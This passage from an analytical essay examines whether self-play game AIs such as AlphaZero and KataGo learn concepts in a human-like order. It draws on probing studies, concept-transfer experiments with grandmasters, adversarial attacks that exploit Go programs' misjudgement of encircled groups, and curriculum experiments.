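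Strong human players don't pursue points regardless of risk either. Wu notes that in many strategy games they choose simple moves when ahead and look for complications when behind. A professional might therefore choose the safe half-point win for the same reason as AlphaGo Zero. The difference between the two goals explains slack moves in won games much better than it explains any mismatch in early learning. It is probably a poor explanation for the mismatch because both kinds of learner play to win and can begin with the same proxy.

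In chess, a clear difference in style can come from different expectations about the opponent. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes a position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves were just as safe and gave White a chance to go wrong. If AlphaZero's evaluation assumed perfect replies, those moves offered no advantage, because they also led to a draw. The grandmaster had the same goal but expected a human opponent to make mistakes.

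## Whether human-like order leads to human-like competence

Suppose a self-play agent learned about material before king safety, as AlphaZero did, and then kept to the human order for the rest of its training. It would be natural to expect such an agent to play like a strong person and make a strong person's mistakes. That expectation relies on three steps:

1. If two learners acquire concepts in a similar order, the concepts depend on one another in similar ways for both.
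2. If the dependencies are similar, both learners end up with similar concepts.
3. If their concepts are similar, they are good at the same things and fail in the same positions.

Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have only about a 50% chance of holding.

### Teaching a late concept early

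A learner can acquire one concept before another for many reasons besides needing the first to learn the second. Saxe and colleagues' network learned broad distinctions before narrow ones because the broad ones accounted for more of the data, not because the narrow ones required them. Researchers can test whether a late concept depends on earlier ones by trying to teach it before them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that people lack in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. One of the networks they trained was an AlphaZero checkpoint from 16,000 training steps, when the program still valued pieces crudely. They trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on a small set of positions illustrating a concept from late in training, then tested it on new positions illustrating the same concept.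 It agreed with the finished network about as often as a checkpoint that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to produce.

This suggests that a concept can come late in self-play without depending on everything the agent learned before it. But the pupil also improved on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it may have picked up some prerequisites from the same training. The concepts also weren't typical, because Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of their candidates when selecting for teachability. The test measured only whether the pupil chose the same move as the finished network, and the pupil could learn to do that without understanding the reason for the move.

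### Human concepts in the later layers

McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero ends up with many human concepts despite learning without human games. This somewhat supports the idea that similar learning leads to similar concepts, but the resemblance doesn't increase steadily with training.

Stockfish 8 has a score for imbalance, which covers combinations of pieces such as two bishops. After about 100,000 training steps, probes of AlphaZero's later layers became worse at predicting this score. AlphaZero may have evaluated these combinations fairly conventionally at first and then developed its own evaluation. Earlier analysis of its games had already suggested that it evaluated them differently from Stockfish.

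McGrath and colleagues point out that the later layers might instead have used the information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for threats and for the difference in piece counts also peaks in an early layer and then falls. Since AlphaZero's piece values ended up close to the textbook ones and imbalance had little effect on its evaluation, the change in probe accuracy is weak evidence that its judgement moved away from human judgement.

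Disagreement with Stockfish isn't necessarily disagreement with people, either. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe of the finished network was furthest from Stockfish's total score. In all 12 of those where the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search continues through exchanges. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to account for the danger to the queen. A human player would notice that danger too.

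Human concepts also fade in the later layers of a network that did not learn by self-play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a Transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained on annotated human games. It plays at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov and colleagues probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. The probes were up to about 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15.

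They also tested the network on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Probes trained on ordinary chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these positions, depending on the concept and the type of probe. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. An outpost is the same idea in both games, so the network's representation of it, or at least the part the probe relied on, seems tied to familiar arrangements of pieces.

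Lomasov and colleagues conclude that networks become less human-like as they get better at chess. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared the layers of one trained network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. Human concepts may fade in the last layers because those layers have to turn a judgement of the position into a move, and may no longer need a separate record of, for example, who controls the centre. The study does show that this fading can happen without self-play, so the similar pattern in AlphaZero need not come from self-play.

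### Agreement with professional Go players

Moves allow a more direct comparison than probes do. Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in amateur Go games, then compared it with AlphaGo Zero's own networks on a separate set of professional games.

| Network | How it learned | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games | 54.3% |
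| 20 blocks | Three days of self-play | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, beat the human-trained program within its first 24 hours of training, although it was worse at predicting professional moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from that of human players. They also write that the human-trained network was better at predicting who would win professional games, but in their table AlphaGo Zero has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.

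AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network was stronger than the 20-block one and also matched professionals' moves more often. Its size may be part of the reason, but AlphaGo Zero could get stronger without its moves becoming less human.

In *ELF OpenGo*, most of the program's improvement came after its agreement with professionals had levelled off at 125,000 steps. It took about a million steps to match the earlier version that had beaten professionals, and by the end of training it was winning 60% of its games against that version.

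ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals stayed level, which doesn't quite fit the impression that the program learned as humans do for a while and then moved away from human play. In that case, agreement should have kept falling. The program may have gained agreement in some kinds of position and lost it in others. Agreement also had limited room to rise, because many Go positions have several good moves and even the network trained to imitate people matched professionals only 54.3% of the time on its own test set.

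### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether self-play produced only human concepts by searching AlphaZero's network without starting from a human list. If it did, strong players would have nothing to learn from AlphaZero except better calculation.

They began with positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with some of the poorer lines it rejected. They assumed that the program preferred its line because of some concept, and that the concept corresponded to a direction, v, in the network's internal activity. They looked for a direction that used as few of the network's numbers as possible and satisfied

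v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every move t. Here z⁺ₜ is the activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activity after t moves of a poorer one. The chosen line therefore always scores at least as high on the concept as the poorer lines. If the concept is something to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier checkpoint, then tested those for novelty. They reconstructed each concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept it only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was consistently better. This removed another 27.1%. The network's activity was also slightly more varied for AlphaZero's games, spanning 8,269 independent dimensions in one late layer, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games.

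But the network had trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent positions like those in more detail. A concept that is new by this measure is missing from the network's representation of human games, but people may still know it.

The researchers then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four of the world's best players. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved about four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and only AlphaZero's move counted as correct.

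| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the results for the 13 concepts imply one of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

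The experiment had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's moves in between. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may just have learned to look for surprising moves, though grandmasters do that anyway. The results are a promising sign that people can learn these concepts from a few examples, but the experiment is too small to show which concepts they learned.

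### Familiar ideas with different priorities

The concepts were mostly new combinations of ideas that the players already knew. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

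Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both old ideas in chess, but it was unusual to use the first to make the second possible, and to sacrifice a queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because Black could then try to hold on to extra material. AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space and leaving Black's rook badly placed.

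*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* suggests that people rely on general principles, such as bringing the king to safety early, which influence the ideas they consider in a position. AlphaZero learned for itself when each idea matters. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so they could consider the right idea without giving it the same priority as AlphaZero did.

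Two players can share concepts such as space, material and king safety and still choose very different moves. Knowing when each player learned those concepts wouldn't reveal the difference, because it doesn't show how the player weighs them against each other. Schut and colleagues searched only for concepts from late in training, so their results also can't show whether AlphaZero's priorities were more human-like earlier.

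### Encircled groups in Go

Capturing is among the first things that both human beginners and AlphaGo Zero concentrate on in Go, but this shared early focus does not guarantee human-like competence. Superhuman programs are usually very reliable at judging whether a group is about to run out of liberties, yet they can misjudge this badly when the group forms a ring.

In such a position, a program's stones form a ring around some enemy stones, and other enemy stones surround the ring. The program may treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo discovered this one and won the great majority of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. The attacking program was otherwise a poor player. It lost to amateurs, who could see the danger both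 to the ring and to the attacker's own stones.

Human experts learned the method by studying the games and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Different programs had the same weakness, so the weakness was probably not an accident of one training run.

The networks probably misjudge large rings of stones because they estimate liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. This works well for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the information can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties more than once. Large rings are rare in self-play, so a program using this method would lose very few games because of it. A person who knows the rule for capturing can count the liberties even in a shape they have never seen.

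KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions with encircled groups to its training, some from games against the attacking program and others found by online players. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), this stopped the original attack, but researchers soon trained a new attacker that used the same general idea. The new attacker won about two-thirds of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at a superhuman setting, and about a quarter when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions.

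By 2025, researchers had also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, as well as a Transformer in place of the convolutional network. New attacks on encircled groups still beat these programs. KataGo was still training in 2026, and its newer networks are stronger overall. But it was already superhuman when researchers found the weakness, so only new attacks on the latest networks could test whether the weakness is gone.

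The evidence is mixed on whether the order of learning predicts competence. Programs learned ladders late and kept making mistakes with them, as we would expect if it did. But they learned to capture stones early and still misjudge captures involving encircled groups, a shape that amateurs can read. Learning a concept early evidently doesn't ensure that a program can apply it everywhere a person would.

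### Changing the order and testing the result

All of this evidence comes from agents whose learning order nobody had deliberately changed. Testing whether order affects final competence requires changing it and comparing the finished agents. West and colleagues changed which part of the game their agents learned first, and ordinary agents eventually caught up with them, but the experiments measured only wins.

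Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer in *When Search Teaches Style* by changing what AlphaZero-type agents practised and testing what they retained. They used Go and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. A separate program identified urgent tactical moves, such as blocking an opponent's row in Gomoku or rescuing a group in atari in Go. During training, one group of agents received no guidance. For a second group, the program raised the probability of these moves at the start of each search. For a third, it restricted the search to moves it classified as forced, if there were any.

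All three kinds of agent started from the same random weights and trained for 40 rounds. Li and colleagues then removed the guidance and measured how often each agent found a necessary defensive move.

| Game | No guidance in training | Higher probabilities | Restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 13.8% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Go | 0.6% | 31.6% | 33.8% |

The guided agents had clearly learned something lasting. But when Li and colleagues turned the guidance back on, the agents trained with the restricted search found almost every defensive move, so most of their apparent skill still depended on the guidance.

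The agents' learning was also narrow. In one Gomoku run, the agent trained with the restricted search defended correctly in 47 of 271 new positions of a familiar type, while the unguided agent defended correctly in none. On 1,500 positions with unfamiliar shapes, they defended correctly in 67 and 48 respectively, a difference of just over one percentage point. The guided agent seems to have learned particular patterns rather than a general rule about blocking threats, much as Go programs can learn to capture ordinary groups without learning to capture rings.

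Li and colleagues varied the guidance but not the order of the lessons, and they measured moves rather than the concepts inside the network. Their agents were also very weak, since the Go agents had played only about 1,300 games. The experiment shows that early practice can have a lasting effect on a network, but not whether that effect would persist through training to a superhuman level.

A direct test could give two sets of agents the same ladder exercises, one set near the start of training and the other much later. Both would then need a long period of ordinary self-play, so that the later lessons had no advantage from being more recent. Each set would need several runs, because AlphaZero runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with different favourite openings. Researchers could then probe the finished networks for ladders and related concepts, and test the agents on long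 ladders and encircled groups that neither set had seen in training. If the agents taught early did better on both tests, the order of learning would have affected more than the skill the exercises taught.
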